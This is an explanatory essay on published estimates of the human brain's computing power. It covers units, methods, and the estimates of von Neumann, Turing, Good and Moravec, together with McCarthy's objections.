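# Estimates of the Human Brain's Computing Power, from von Neumann to the 2020s

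## What is being estimated, and in what units

A brain compute estimate is a published figure for the rate at which the human brain processes information, or for the rate at which a computer would have to run to match or simulate it. Mathematicians, roboticists, engineers, futurists and forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) have produced such figures since the 1940s. An early one, from the mathematician John von Neumann in 1958, is about 10^11 bits per second. Some later ones reach 10^28 operations per second or more, which is 17 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) higher.

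Many of these figures began as inputs to a forecast. Someone who believes that the brain's work takes 10^16 operations per second can use the trend in computer prices to predict when a machine of that speed will become affordable. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil both argued this way. Other estimates come from neuroscientists and engineers who wanted to know how big a computer they would need to simulate brain tissue. Simulating the tissue can take a very different number of operations from doing the brain's work.

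### Neurons, synapses and impulses

Neurons are cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals. A neuron collects signals along branching extensions called dendrites. When the voltage across its membrane passes a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical impulse, or spike, down a long fibre called the axon. The axon splits into branches, and each branch ends at a synapse, a junction with another neuron. An impulse that arrives there can release chemicals that raise or lower the receiving neuron's voltage. The size of this change is the synaptic weight, and changes in these weights are a large part of learning.

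The usual estimate today is that the human brain has 86 billion neurons. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) traces that number to a 2009 study of four brains, all male. A later study used the same technique on five female brains and found an average of about 67 billion. Goriely concludes that the true average could be between 61 and 99 billion. Synapses are harder to count, because they are visible only under an electron microscope and start to decay soon after death. Most estimates fall between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses per neuron, or 10^14 to 10^15 in total, according to *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

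The firing rate is even less certain. A neuron can fire more than 100 times per second at its peak, but the average is far lower, and electrodes tend to record the most active cells. Each impulse uses energy, so the brain's energy supply limits the average rate and offers a way to estimate it without relying on such recordings. In *Neuron firing rates in humans*, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, extrapolated from an energy calculation for the cortex. It estimated an average of about 0.29 impulses per second for the whole brain, and probably less than 1.82. Carlsmith used 0.1 to 1, but noted that the experts he consulted tended to use 1 to 10.

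### The units

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and bits per second measure a flow of information, which can be measured at many places in a person. Von Neumann's figure is the sum of the signals that ten billion nerve cells take in. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) uses the game of Twenty Questions to illustrate the speed of thought. Twenty yes-or-no answers can single out one item among about a million, and the player who thinks of the item needs only a few seconds, so the rate is 10 bits per second or less. Both figures describe the human brain in bits per second, but they differ by ten orders of magnitude.

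Instructions per second measure processor speed. An instruction is one step of a program, such as fetching a number, adding two numbers or jumping to another line. Engineers used to quote speeds in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. Moravec's best-known figure for the brain is 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

FLOP/s, the unit of most recent estimates, stands for floating point operations per second. Computers store a floating point number as a set of digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. A FLOP is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two such numbers. The standard length for these numbers is 32 bits, but 16 is common in AI, and Carlsmith guesses that 8 would be enough for a synapse. Many instructions do no arithmetic, while one instruction on a modern chip can do many arithmetic operations at once, so there is no fixed rate for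 converting MIPS to FLOP/s.

A synaptic operation is one impulse arriving at one synapse. Converting this unit into computer operations requires deciding how much arithmetic to count for each arrival. Carlsmith's low figure is one FLOP, which adds the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. His high figure is 100, which leaves room for the 40 FLOPs that the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed for the way a synapse's response rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds. Kurzweil allowed 1,000 in a 2005 upper estimate.

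Conversions from bits are just as loose. In 1996 the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas estimated a rate of 10^14 bits per second for the brain, divided it by 64 because large supercomputers handled numbers 64 bits long, and got about 10^12 FLOP/s. Two years later the philosopher Nick Bostrom assigned 5 bits to each signal at a synapse and counted every bit as one operation. Neither choice is a mistake, but the two conversions give results that differ by a factor of 64 even for the same bit rate.

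None of these units measures memory or the speed at which data moves between memory and processor. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al.) describes these as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains. By its comparison, El Capitan, a current supercomputer rated at 1.74×10^18 FLOP/s, has about 42,400 times the processing power of the 2004 Earth Simulator but only about 540 times the memory. A computer that meets an estimate in FLOP/s may therefore still lack the memory to hold a model of the brain.

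### The usual formula

Most estimates come from one multiplication:

operations per second = neurons × synapses per neuron × impulses per neuron per second × operations per impulse at a synapse

The first three terms give synaptic operations per second. The fourth turns them into computer operations. Here is an invented example, with two sets of inputs that a careful person could defend today:

| Input | First estimator | Second estimator |
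|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 86 billion | 86 billion |
| Synapses per neuron | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Impulses per neuron per second | 0.5 | 5 |
| FLOPs per impulse at a synapse | 1 | 25 |
| Result | 8.6×10^13 FLOP/s | 8.6×10^16 FLOP/s |

The two people's results differ by a factor of 1,000 (4 × 10 × 25), although they agree on the number of neurons and the method. Uncertainty about the neuron count would add less than a factor of two.

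Published work shows the same sensitivity. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a range of 8.6×10^16 to 1.72×10^18 FLOP/s. It multiplies 86 billion neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 FLOPs per impulse and by 1,000 to 2,000 impulses per second, the fastest rate that a neuron's recovery time permits. At one impulse per second, the same calculation gives 8.6×10^13 to 8.6×10^14 FLOP/s.

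The formula also includes operations only for synapses that are receiving an impulse. Many simulation programs instead update every synapse at a fixed interval, typically every 0.1 milliseconds. For a neuron with 10,000 synapses, each receiving one impulse per second, that means 10^8 updates per second, compared with 10^4 under the formula. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that computing synapses only when impulses arrive would reduce the computation needed for a whole-brain model by several orders of magnitude, though the reduction is smaller in dense networks with a lot of firing.

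### Four methods

Estimators using what Carlsmith calls the mechanistic method count the brain's parts and events and assign each an amount of computation. Most often they multiply the number of synapses by the rate of impulses, but they can also count larger or smaller parts. The answer depends heavily on which parts they think matter.

The functional method bases its estimate on the work the brain does rather than on its parts. It takes one region whose work a computer can already do, finds how much computing that work takes, and scales up to the whole brain. Moravec did this with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The scaling is a large source of uncertainty. Carlsmith (2020), *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, gives a scaling factor from retina to brain of between 10^3 and 10^6, depending on whether one scales by mass, volume, energy use,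 or the number of neurons or synapses.

The limit method gives an upper bound on the brain's computing power. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, which is 2.97×10^-21 joules at body temperature. *Does a label survive the loop?* (2026) calculates from this that a brain running on 20 watts can rewrite at most 6.7×10^21 bits per second. The method does not estimate how far below this limit the brain works.

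The communication method estimates the brain's computing power from the rate at which signals move between its parts. In *Brain performance in FLOPS*, AI Impacts used a benchmark called TEPS (traversed edges per second), which measures how fast a computer follows links through a large network. The group estimated the brain's performance at 1.8×10^13 to 6.4×10^14 TEPS, then used the ratio of TEPS to FLOP/s in eight supercomputers to convert this to roughly 10^16 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s. It did not investigate whether brains have the same ratio.

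### Three questions that authors often merge

Estimating how much computing the brain does requires a rule for what counts as a single computation. Unlike a processor, the brain has no documented list of operations to count. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) acknowledges that the question of the brain's computing power has "no canonical answer". It uses a figure of 10^16 FLOP/s, within a band from 10^15 to 10^17, as a unit of comparison, and does not claim that this much hardware would reproduce a mind.

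Carlsmith asked a different question, which was how much computing would be enough to match what the brain can do. He explained it with an analogy. Suppose you want to build a brick bridge and the only bridge you know is an old one. You can count its bricks if it is brick, or try to work out how many bricks could replace the steel if it is steel. Either way you may learn that 100,000 bricks are enough, but you will not learn the smallest number you need. The question of how many bricks are "equivalent" to a steel bridge has no definite meaning.

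Other estimates give the computing power needed to simulate the brain's biology. In 2008, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published *Whole Brain Emulation*, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's roadmap for building a computer model of a particular brain that behaves as that brain does. Their estimates for a human brain run from 10^15 FLOP/s for a model of groups of neurons, through 10^18 for individual neurons that fire impulses, to 10^43 for the behaviour of single molecules. Nobody knows which level of detail would suffice, and Zanichelli and colleagues still call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain".

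The three answers can be far apart, as a pocket calculator shows. It does a handful of sums per second, and almost any computer can match it. Simulating every electron in its circuits would take more computing power than a supercomputer has. So a high figure for simulating the brain in fine detail is no evidence that the brain computes that much, or that a machine with the same abilities would have to. But if a model at some level of detail reproduces what the brain can do, the minimum needed to match the brain's abilities is no more than the computing power that model uses.

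Matching a brain's abilities also requires different software from reproducing its biology. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. It might write convincingly in that person's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would most likely make one up. An emulation would have the memory or report that it was missing.

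### Running and training

Nearly all estimates of the brain's computing power concern the computation needed each second to run a system, measured in FLOP/s. AI systems based on machine learning must also be trained, which means a computer adjusts them over many examples until they perform well. The computation used for training is measured as a total, in FLOPs.

Training a network can take far more computation than running it. By the figures Carlsmith cites, ResNet-152, a network that sorts images into categories, uses about 10^10 FLOPs to classify one image and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times more. A computer that sustained 10^15 FLOP/s could classify 100,000 images per second with the finished network, but would need nearly three hours to train it. A machine fast enough to run a brain-like system might therefore be much too slow to train one in a reasonable time. Brain simulations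 have a similar stage, in which researchers fit the model to recordings from real tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues left the computation for this stage out of their estimates because they found too little data to quantify it.

### The main figures, 1958 to 2026

The entries below for other people's work come from two literature reviews, one by Carlsmith and one in the Future of Humanity Institute roadmap. They include an energy-based estimate by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle and one by the engineer Eric Drexler, who compared AI systems with the brain regions that do similar work. The reviews disagree about two of the highest figures, so the top of the historical range depends partly on which review is used. For the philosopher Paul Thagard, who suggested counting protein molecules as processors, Carlsmith gives 10^21 and the roadmap gives 10^23. For the physicist Jack Tuszynski, who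 counted changes of state in microtubules (tiny protein tubes inside cells), Carlsmith gives 10^21 and the roadmap gives 10^28.

| Year | Source | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Von Neumann | 10^11 bits/s | Signals taken in by all neurons |
| 1989 | Merkle | 10^13 to 10^16 operations/s | Energy spent on impulses |
| 1996 | Freitas | 10^14 bits/s | Synapses × firing rate |
| 1998 | Bostrom | 10^17 operations/s | Synapses × firing rate × 5 bits |
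| 1998 | Moravec | 10^14 instructions/s | Functional method, from the retina |
| 1999 | Kurzweil | 2×10^16 calculations/s | Synapses × calculation rate |
| 2002 | Thagard | 10^21 or 10^23 operations/s | Protein molecules |
| 2006 | Tuszynski | 10^21 or 10^28 FLOP/s | Microtubules |
| 2008 | Future of Humanity Institute | 10^15 to 10^43 FLOP/s | Emulation, by level of detail |
| 2016 | Sandberg | 2×10^22 operations/s at most | Limit method |
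| 2019 | Drexler | 10^15 FLOP/s is enough | Functional method, from AI systems |
| 2020 | Carlsmith | 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s | Mechanistic method |
| 2025 | *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* | 8.6×10^16 to 1.72×10^18 FLOP/s | Neurons × maximum firing rate |
| 2026 | *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* | 10^16 FLOP/s | Reference unit, from earlier reviews |

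## Turing, von Neumann and the cyberneticists, 1945 to 1965

The first people to compare brains with electronic computers mostly counted switches and bits of memory. Von Neumann did the largest share of this work, alongside the mathematician Alan Turing, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and others around cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. They knew that electronic parts were already at least a thousand times faster than nerve cells. The brain had more parts and probably a larger memory, so they tried to estimate those quantities. When they gave rates per second, it was mostly to work out some other figure.

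### The neuron as a switch

Comparing a neuron with a computer part first required a simplified model of the neuron, which McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described in 1943. Their model neuron has only two states, firing and resting, and its inputs are either excitatory or inhibitory. It fires when the number of excitatory inputs receiving an impulse at the same moment reaches a set threshold and no inhibitory input receives one. After a fixed delay, it passes an impulse on. With two excitatory inputs, it works as a logical "and" if its threshold is two, and as an "or" if its threshold is one.

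Two years later, von Neumann (1945) used this neuron to explain a computer in *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC*, the first widely circulated description of a machine that stores its own program. He compared the arithmetic unit, control unit and memory to the associative neurons of the human nervous system, and the input and output devices to its sensory and motor neurons. Following McCulloch and Pitts, he left out complications such as shifting thresholds and the adding-up of impulses over time. Telegraph relays or vacuum tubes (glass valves in which the voltage on a wire grid lets a current through or stops it) could imitate the simplified neuron. He put the reaction time of a tube at about a microsecond and of a human synapse at about a millisecond, which made the tube about a thousand times faster.

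McCulloch and Pitts had also proved a theorem about networks of these neurons. In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture he gave at the Hixon Symposium in Pasadena in September 1948, von Neumann said it implied that if someone can describe a behaviour completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words, some finite network can carry it out. He thought this refuted the claim that the brain's functions are too complicated for any mechanism. But it left open whether the network would be small enough to fit inside the organism, which helps to explain why the number of components seemed so important.

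Von Neumann knew he was simplifying. Some of the body's control loops run partly through the chemistry of the blood, and a weakly stimulated neuron responds by degrees. He asked his audience to accept the oversimplification, and pointed out that a vacuum tube is also a continuous device, which engineers run as a switch. McCulloch had fewer reservations. At the same symposium, his *Why the Mind Is in the Head* called the nervous system a logical machine "par excellence". In *The Brain Computing Machine* (1949), written for electrical engineers, he likened the brain to a digital computer made of ten billion relays.

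### Neurons against vacuum tubes

Two of the largest computers of 1948, the US Army's ENIAC and IBM's SSEC, each had about 20,000 switching elements. Von Neumann estimated that the central nervous system had about 10^10 neurons. He thought the true number could be up to ten times higher but not lower, a range that just includes today's estimate of 86 billion. By his count, the nervous system was roughly a million times larger than any computer. He did not expect the gap to close soon. The next machines would have only 2,000 to 6,000 tubes, because their designers had found other ways to build memory, and he saw little chance of going far beyond 10,000 with the techniques of the time.

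A vacuum tube took up about a billion times the volume of a neuron and used about a billion times the energy. Von Neumann traced this to the thickness of the part that controls each device. In a tube, that part is the gap between the grid and the cathode, the electrode that gives off electrons, and it is about a millimetre deep. In a neuron, it is the membrane, which is about a thousandth as thick. Because volume grows with the cube of length, this thousandfold difference in thickness corresponds to a billionfold difference in volume.

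But a tube could switch about a million times per second in a computer, while a neuron needed at least 5 milliseconds to recover and so could fire at most 200 times per second. The ratio is 5,000, which von Neumann cut to about 2,000 because tubes in computers did not switch at every opportunity. A tube therefore did somewhat over a thousand times as much as a neuron but used a billion times as much energy, so he called it about a million times less efficient.

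Von Neumann combined the component counts with the speeds in five lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949. His colleague Arthur Burks later reconstructed the lectures from a poor transcript and listeners' notes. In the version published in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann 1966), he divided the brain's million-fold lead in components by the machine's 5,000-fold lead in speed, and concluded that the nervous system outperformed the machine by a factor of roughly 200. The million is a generous rounding, since the ratio of ten billion neurons to ENIAC's 20,000 tubes is 500,000, which would reduce the factor to 100.

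Von Neumann thought the comparison overstated the machine's power relative to the brain's. The number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of components, so a system with ten times as many components can do much more than ten times as much. Some tasks are also impossible below a certain level of complexity.

His energy calculation from the same 1949 lectures is closer to a modern brain compute estimate, because it includes a processing rate for the whole brain. In Burks's summary, von Neumann supposed that the brain uses 25 watts and that each of its 10^10 neurons fires about 10 times per second. That makes 10^11 firings per second, a figure he needed only to find the energy of a single firing, about 3×10^-10 joules. A tube that drew 6 watts and switched 100,000 times per second used 6×10^-5 joules per switching, or 200,000 times as much.

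Von Neumann also calculated the minimum energy that thermodynamics allows for a two-way decision. At about 300 kelvin it is 3×10^-21 joules, nearly the same as Landauer's principle gives for erasing one bit. Neurons used about 10^11 times more. He could not explain the difference but suspected that reliability had something to do with it. Dividing 25 watts by the minimum gives an upper bound of about 8×10^21 decisions per second, which is close to what the limit method gives today and almost 11 orders of magnitude above his estimate of the brain's total firing rate.

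Von Neumann was much vaguer about memory. He said that counting the impressions a person receives in a lifetime gave numbers like 10^15 bits. He put little faith in such estimates, but thought the true capacity was probably above 10^10 bits. He also doubted that memories were stored in the neurons themselves. Engineers had learned that building a large memory out of switching elements was impractical, and he guessed that nature had also found something better.

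### Turing's estimate of storage

Turing (1950) discussed the same range of memory sizes in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the paper that introduced the imitation game. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Near the end of the paper, Turing asked what a machine would need to play well. He wrote that estimates of the brain's storage capacity "vary from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits", but did not say whose estimates they were. He leaned toward the lower values. He thought most of the store probably held visual impressions and only a very small fraction served the higher types of thinking.

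Turing said he would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10^9 binary digits of storage to play the imitation game, "at any rate against a blind man". The qualification fits his view of what fills the store, since a blind interrogator would presumably ask less about how things look. He put the capacity of the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2×10^9. A store of 10^7 was already practicable, so memory had to grow a hundredfold. He thought computers probably did not need to be faster, because their counterparts to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, which left a margin of safety to cover losses of speed elsewhere.

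The program still had to be written. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and he calculated that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job. Their output would total about 10^9 digits, equal to the storage he had allowed. He considered this method too slow and proposed building a simpler machine that could be taught like a child.

Turing's range of 10^10 to 10^15 is for the brain's storage capacity, while 10^9 is the storage he thought a machine would need to match one human ability, conversation. He accepted that the nervous system is not a digital machine, but argued that an interrogator could not exploit the difference. He gave the example of the differential analyser, a computer that works with continuous quantities and therefore makes small errors. Asked for the value of pi, it might type 3.13 or 3.15. A digital computer could not predict which,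 but it could choose among such values with suitable probabilities, and the interrogator would find it very difficult to tell the two machines apart. On this view, matching a human ability does not require copying the brain's parts, or even counting them. The functional method later started from the same idea, but its users tried to estimate speed as well as memory.

### The figures in *The Computer and the Brain*

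Von Neumann's best-known figure for the brain comes from a book that he did not live to finish. He wrote it in 1955 and 1956 for a lecture series at Yale, and the university's press published it in 1958, the year after he died. (The 2012 edition has a foreword by Ray Kurzweil.) In the relevant passage von Neumann (1958), in *The Computer & the Brain*, was trying to estimate the capacity of human memory. He multiplied twice:

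14 bits per second per cell × 10^10 cells = 1.4×10^11 bits per second

1.4×10^11 bits per second × 2×10^9 seconds = 2.8×10^20 bits

Von Neumann thought a standard receptor could accept 14 distinct impressions a second, and he counted each as one bit. A receptor is a nerve cell that responds to something other than nerve impulses, such as light, sound or pressure. To multiply this rate by 10^10 nerve cells, he had to assume that every nerve cell is, under suitable conditions, essentially a receptor, either for the outside world or for conditions inside the body. He then took a life of 60 years and assumed that people never truly forget anything. Impressions might leave the centre of attention, but they stayed in memory. He said there was some evidence for this but did not describe it.

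The assumption about receptors is the weakest part of the first step. Most neurons in the brain take their input from other neurons, so the calculation counts the same information again at each cell it passes through. McCulloch's earlier figures show how much this matters. He estimated that each eye has about 100 million light receptors, any of which could fire or stay silent in a given millisecond. That comes to 10^11 bits per second per eye, nearly as much as von Neumann allowed for all the nerve cells. But McCulloch said that only about a hundredth of it reached the brain, because cells further along fire only when many inputs agree. He and Pitts also calculated that an impossibly good pianist, who could strike keys with all ten fingers ten times per second at ten different strengths, would produce about two bits per millisecond.

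Counting one bit per impression is also doubtful, given what von Neumann himself wrote about nerve signals. A nerve that signals pressure fires faster when the pressure is higher, rather than sending the digits of a number. In his Hixon lecture, von Neumann had pointed out that this code is inefficient, because expressing a number of about a million takes a million pulses by counting but only about 20 in binary notation. If the 14 impressions are pulses and only their number matters, a cell can send any of 15 values in a second, from 0 to 14, which amounts to just under 4 bits.

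The memory figure depends on all of this and on the assumption that nothing is forgotten. It is more than 100,000 times the 10^15 bits that von Neumann had mentioned at Illinois. As a check, he compared it with the memory of a computer of the time, 10^5 to 10^6 bits, and judged that the brain's lead in memory was not unreasonably larger than its lead in active components. By his own numbers, though, the brain had at least 10^14 times the computer's memory and about a million times as many active components.

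He kept the same neuron count throughout the decade but changed many of the other inputs:

| Quantity | Lectures of 1948 and 1949 | Book of 1958 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10^10 | 10^10 |
| Recovery time of a neuron | 5 milliseconds | 15 milliseconds |
| Speed advantage of electronic parts | 2,000 to 5,000 | 10^4 to 10^5 |
| Advantage of neurons in volume and power | About 10^9 | 10^8 to 10^9 |
| Power used by the brain | 25 watts | 10 watts |
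| Signals per neuron per second | 10 | 14 |
| Memory | Perhaps 10^15 bits | 2.8×10^20 bits |

Later lists put von Neumann's 10^11 bits per second beside figures in FLOP/s, although it is a rate of input and doesn't measure how much work a cell does on that input. Von Neumann thought his count of the brain's components might be too low, because a neuron with hundreds of synapses might respond to some combinations of them and not to others. In that case one should count synapses instead of cells, which he thought might raise the number of active elements by a factor of 10 to 100. The same factor would raise his input rate to between 10^12 and 10^13 bits per second. Today's figure of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron would raise it to between 10^14 and 10^15, which is where many later estimates lie. Much of the difference between his figure and theirs therefore comes from whether cells or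 synapses are counted.

### Precision and parallel working

Von Neumann inferred from the brain's low precision that it computes differently from a digital machine. Nerves that signal by frequency usually fire 50 to 200 times per second, so they can express a quantity to only two or three decimal places. A computer doing long calculations needs ten or twelve, because early errors grow as later steps build on them. He wrote that "no known computing machine" could work reliably at the brain's level of precision. Signaling by frequency gave the nervous system less precision but more reliability, since losing a pulse changes a frequency far less than losing a digit can change a number.

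Von Neumann inferred from this that the brain does not rely on long chains of calculation. The retina, for instance, reorganises the visual image considerably in only three successive synapses. His two or three decimals of precision correspond to about 7 to 10 bits, which agrees well with Carlsmith's guess, six decades later, that 8 bits would be enough for a synapse.

Small, slow, numerous parts suit a system that does many things at once, and bulky, fast parts suit one that does them in sequence. Von Neumann divided the neuron's advantage in size by its disadvantage in speed and found that nerve tissue could perform about 10^4 times as many actions as electronic parts of the same total volume or power. But he warned against relying on this ratio, for two reasons that a single figure for operations per second also doesn't reflect. Some steps need the results of earlier ones, so they can't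 be done simultaneously however many parts there are. And a machine that does parallel work in sequence needs more memory to store its intermediate results.

Readers have disagreed about how digital von Neumann thought the brain was. In an introduction to the second edition of *The Computer and the Brain*, the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland described the brain as a massively parallel analog machine. A later commentary, *Von Neumann on the brain*, attributes this view more to the Churchlands than to von Neumann. The book's text supports the commentary, since von Neumann discussed analog effects at length but concluded that the nervous system was probably primarily digital. If he was wrong, a count of nerve impulses leaves out part of the brain's computation.

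### The Empire State Building and Niagara Falls

According to a popular remark, an electronic brain with as many vacuum tubes as a person has neurons would be the size of the Empire State Building and need Niagara Falls to cool it. The remark has been credited to McCulloch, among others, but its origin is uncertain. Von Neumann made a similar point with measurements in 1948, saying that ENIAC weighed 30 tons and drew 150 kilowatts, while the nervous system, "functionally about a million times larger", fits inside the skull.

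His numbers can be used to check the remark. ENIAC used about 7.5 watts per tube, so ten billion tubes would use 75 gigawatts. That would warm the Niagara River, which carries roughly 6,000 cubic metres of water per second, by about 3 degrees Celsius. The river could cool the machine but not power it, since the hydroelectric stations at Niagara generate less than 5 gigawatts. Von Neumann allowed several tens of cubic feet for a few thousand tubes, so ten billion would fill about 10^8 cubic feet, or two to three Empire State Buildings.

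The comparison is very different if one counts switchings per second instead of parts. If tubes switch 5,000 times as fast as neurons, two million tubes could switch as often as ten billion neurons firing at their maximum rate. The tubes would need about 15 megawatts, as much as a hundred ENIACs.

### Good's artificial brain

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, gave a lecture at IBM in December 1958 on the prospects for an artificial brain. It focused on the perceptron, an early artificial neural network designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959) gives 5×10^9 neurons for the cerebral cortex, 10^10 for the whole brain and about 10^11 for the whole nervous system.

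Good also reported an estimate that a single concept survives in the mind for about a quarter of a second, and he took each concept to carry at most 6 to 10 bits of new information. These figures imply a rate of thought of at most 24 to 40 bits per second, within a factor of four of the 10 bits per second given in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*.

His forecast did not depend on any such rate. He guessed that a really useful artificial brain, if it came within a century at all, would take 20 years to develop, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", and so would arrive between about 1972 and 1989. He considered success within the century more likely than not. He listed the large number of neurons in the human cortex as an argument against success. In its favor, he expected that within ten years electronic units might be a million times as fast as neurons, small and cheap. He added that designers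 could select improvements intelligently, while evolution was wasteful and blind.

Good also thought that a mechanical brain would probably not be really useful until it was near a critical size. After that, a good enough machine, costing perhaps $100 million, could design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. He returned to this argument in a 1965 essay on the "ultraintelligent machine". A count of the brain's neurons can't show when computers will reach the critical size without an estimate of how much computing each neuron does.

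## Hans Moravec's successive estimates, 1974 to 1998

Hans Moravec began estimating the human brain's computing power in the early 1970s, as a graduate student at the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. He arrived at 10^12 operations per second in 1974, then raised the figure to 10^13 in his 1988 book *Mind Children* and to 10^14 in 1998. He explained his reasons each time, so readers can check which part of the calculation changed.

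Moravec came to the subject through robot vision. He programmed a mainframe computer to steer the Stanford Cart, a wheeled robot with a television camera, by remote control. The Cart moved a metre at a time. He wrote in *Robots That Rove* (1984) that the computer calculated for about 15 minutes before each move. Crossing a large room took about five hours.

In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalled that he reached his first figure, roughly 10^12 operations per second, by estimating the number of switching operations in the brain and comparing it with switching in computer circuits. AI researchers were using computers that ran at about 1 MIPS, a million times slower, and they thought his estimate was far too pessimistic. Moravec was hopeful about closing the gap because the price of a transistor had been falling a hundredfold every decade and Intel had begun making a whole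 computer on a chip. He thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could connect a million such chips within about ten years, for a few billion dollars.

### Two routes to a factor of a million

Moravec set out his reasoning in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), an essay he revised as *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978). He made two comparisons between a person and the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, which ran about a million instructions per second.

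One comparison was about vision. Neurons near the retina perform simple operations on the image, such as subtracting the average brightness of the surroundings from each point, which makes edges stand out. Moravec assumed that the visual cortex, which processes the image further, does as much computing for its size as the retina. He estimated that the cortex is a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons needed for one simple operation, so he credited it with a thousand operations per image. The eye handles about ten images per second, and he assumed each image has a million points, one for each fibre in the optic nerve. On a PDP-10, a carefully written program took at least 10 seconds to apply one operation to a picture of 256 × 256 points, so a million points would take about 160 seconds.

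Human vision: 1,000 operations × 10 images per second = 10,000 operations per second

PDP-10: 1 operation in 160 seconds

Gap: 10,000 × 160 = 1.6 million

A computer is more flexible than nerve tissue, so it may not have to apply every operation to every part of every picture. Moravec allowed "an order of magnitude" for this, which was a guess, and rounded the gap to 100,000. The result also depends on the programming. He estimated that programs in interpreted Lisp, a language popular in AI research, would have needed 10 to 100 times as many PDP-10s.

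Moravec also wanted a measure that didn't depend on any particular task. He proposed that a thing computes to the extent that its changes are hard to predict, so a stationary rock does very little computing and a bee does a lot. If a system can move to any of N equally likely states in t seconds, its "compute power" is

log2(N) ÷ t bits per second

A PDP-10 instruction combined one of 2^5 commands with one of 2^4 accumulators (fast storage cells) and one of 2^18 memory locations. That makes 2^27 possible instructions, or 27 bits per microsecond. But many sequences of instructions lead to the same outcome, because their order often doesn't matter. Moravec corrected for this and was left with 8.5 million bits per second. For the brain, he assumed 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not firing and each able to change once per millisecond:

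40×10^9 bits ÷ 0.001 seconds = 4×10^13 bits per second

The brain's figure is nearly 5 million times the computer's, which Moravec rounded to "about a million".

This estimate is almost 300 times von Neumann's 1.4×10^11 bits per second. Moravec assumed four times as many neurons and 1,000 bits per second for each, compared with von Neumann's 14. A neuron produces 1,000 bits per second only if it is equally likely to fire or not fire in every millisecond, which means about 500 impulses per second. Moravec's full formula weights each outcome by its probability. At one impulse per second, the top of Carlsmith's range for the average firing rate, the formula gives about 11 bits per second for each neuron and about 4.6×10^11 for the brain.

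Moravec would not have accepted the lower figure as the right comparison, because he was measuring what neurons could do if evolution connected them in the best possible way. But then the fair comparison is with what the computer's parts could do if an engineer rewired them. He calculated that a processor made of 100,000 devices that switch in 100 nanoseconds has a potential of 10^12 bits per second, only 40 times less than the brain. He acknowledged that much of the million-fold gap came from treating the brain and the computer differently, but defended this by arguing that programming a computer is far easier than rewiring one.

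The two comparisons seem to confirm each other, partly because of rounding. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978), a version for general readers, Moravec explained that the visual cortex is about a tenth of the brain, so a gap of 100,000 for vision implies a gap of a million for the whole. Without the allowance for flexibility, the vision argument would give 16 million. The popular version doesn't mention the allowance, but it equates 10,000 operations per second with 3 million per hour instead of 36 million. The error, if it was one, lowers the gap by about as much as the missing allowance would.

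Moravec's figure of 4×10^13 bits per second is a larger number than his 1974 estimate but describes the same computing power. Both equal 10^12 instructions per second, the combined speed of a million PDP-10s each running a million instructions per second.

### McCarthy's objections

Moravec's advisor at Stanford was John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence". McCarthy believed that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked ideas. He replied to the essay the same month, in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976).

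He saw no guarantee that existing ideas in AI could produce human-level intelligence or vision, even with a billion times the processing power then available, a thousand times more than Moravec wanted. He also thought that computers of the time, "well enough programmed", could reach human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision. Both opinions follow from the belief that programs were the real obstacle. He conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's million-fold increase.

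Moravec had written that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known and lacked only the computing power to run them. McCarthy called this "simply false" and argued against it using Moravec's own arithmetic. If the visual system applies 1,000 operations to an image and a PDP-10 needs 160 seconds for each operation, the computer can do everything the visual system does to one image in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. The newer KL-10 model would need about 9 hours. McCarthy reasoned that Moravec, who had already used several times that much computer time, should have been able to demonstrate brute-force vision on a single picture.

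The objection is a good one, because a slow computer explains why a robot can't see in real time but not why no program could interpret a photograph over a weekend. Moravec gave a partial answer in his 1978 revision, although he didn't present it as a reply. His vision programs took several minutes per image, and he often had to process tens of images to find out whether a change had helped. Many promising ideas would have made the programs 10 or 100 times slower, stretching a test to days or weeks. If so, slow machines were delaying the discovery of good programs, including some that a slow machine could have run. That supports Moravec's view that a lack of computing power was holding up research, but not his claim that the solutions were already known.

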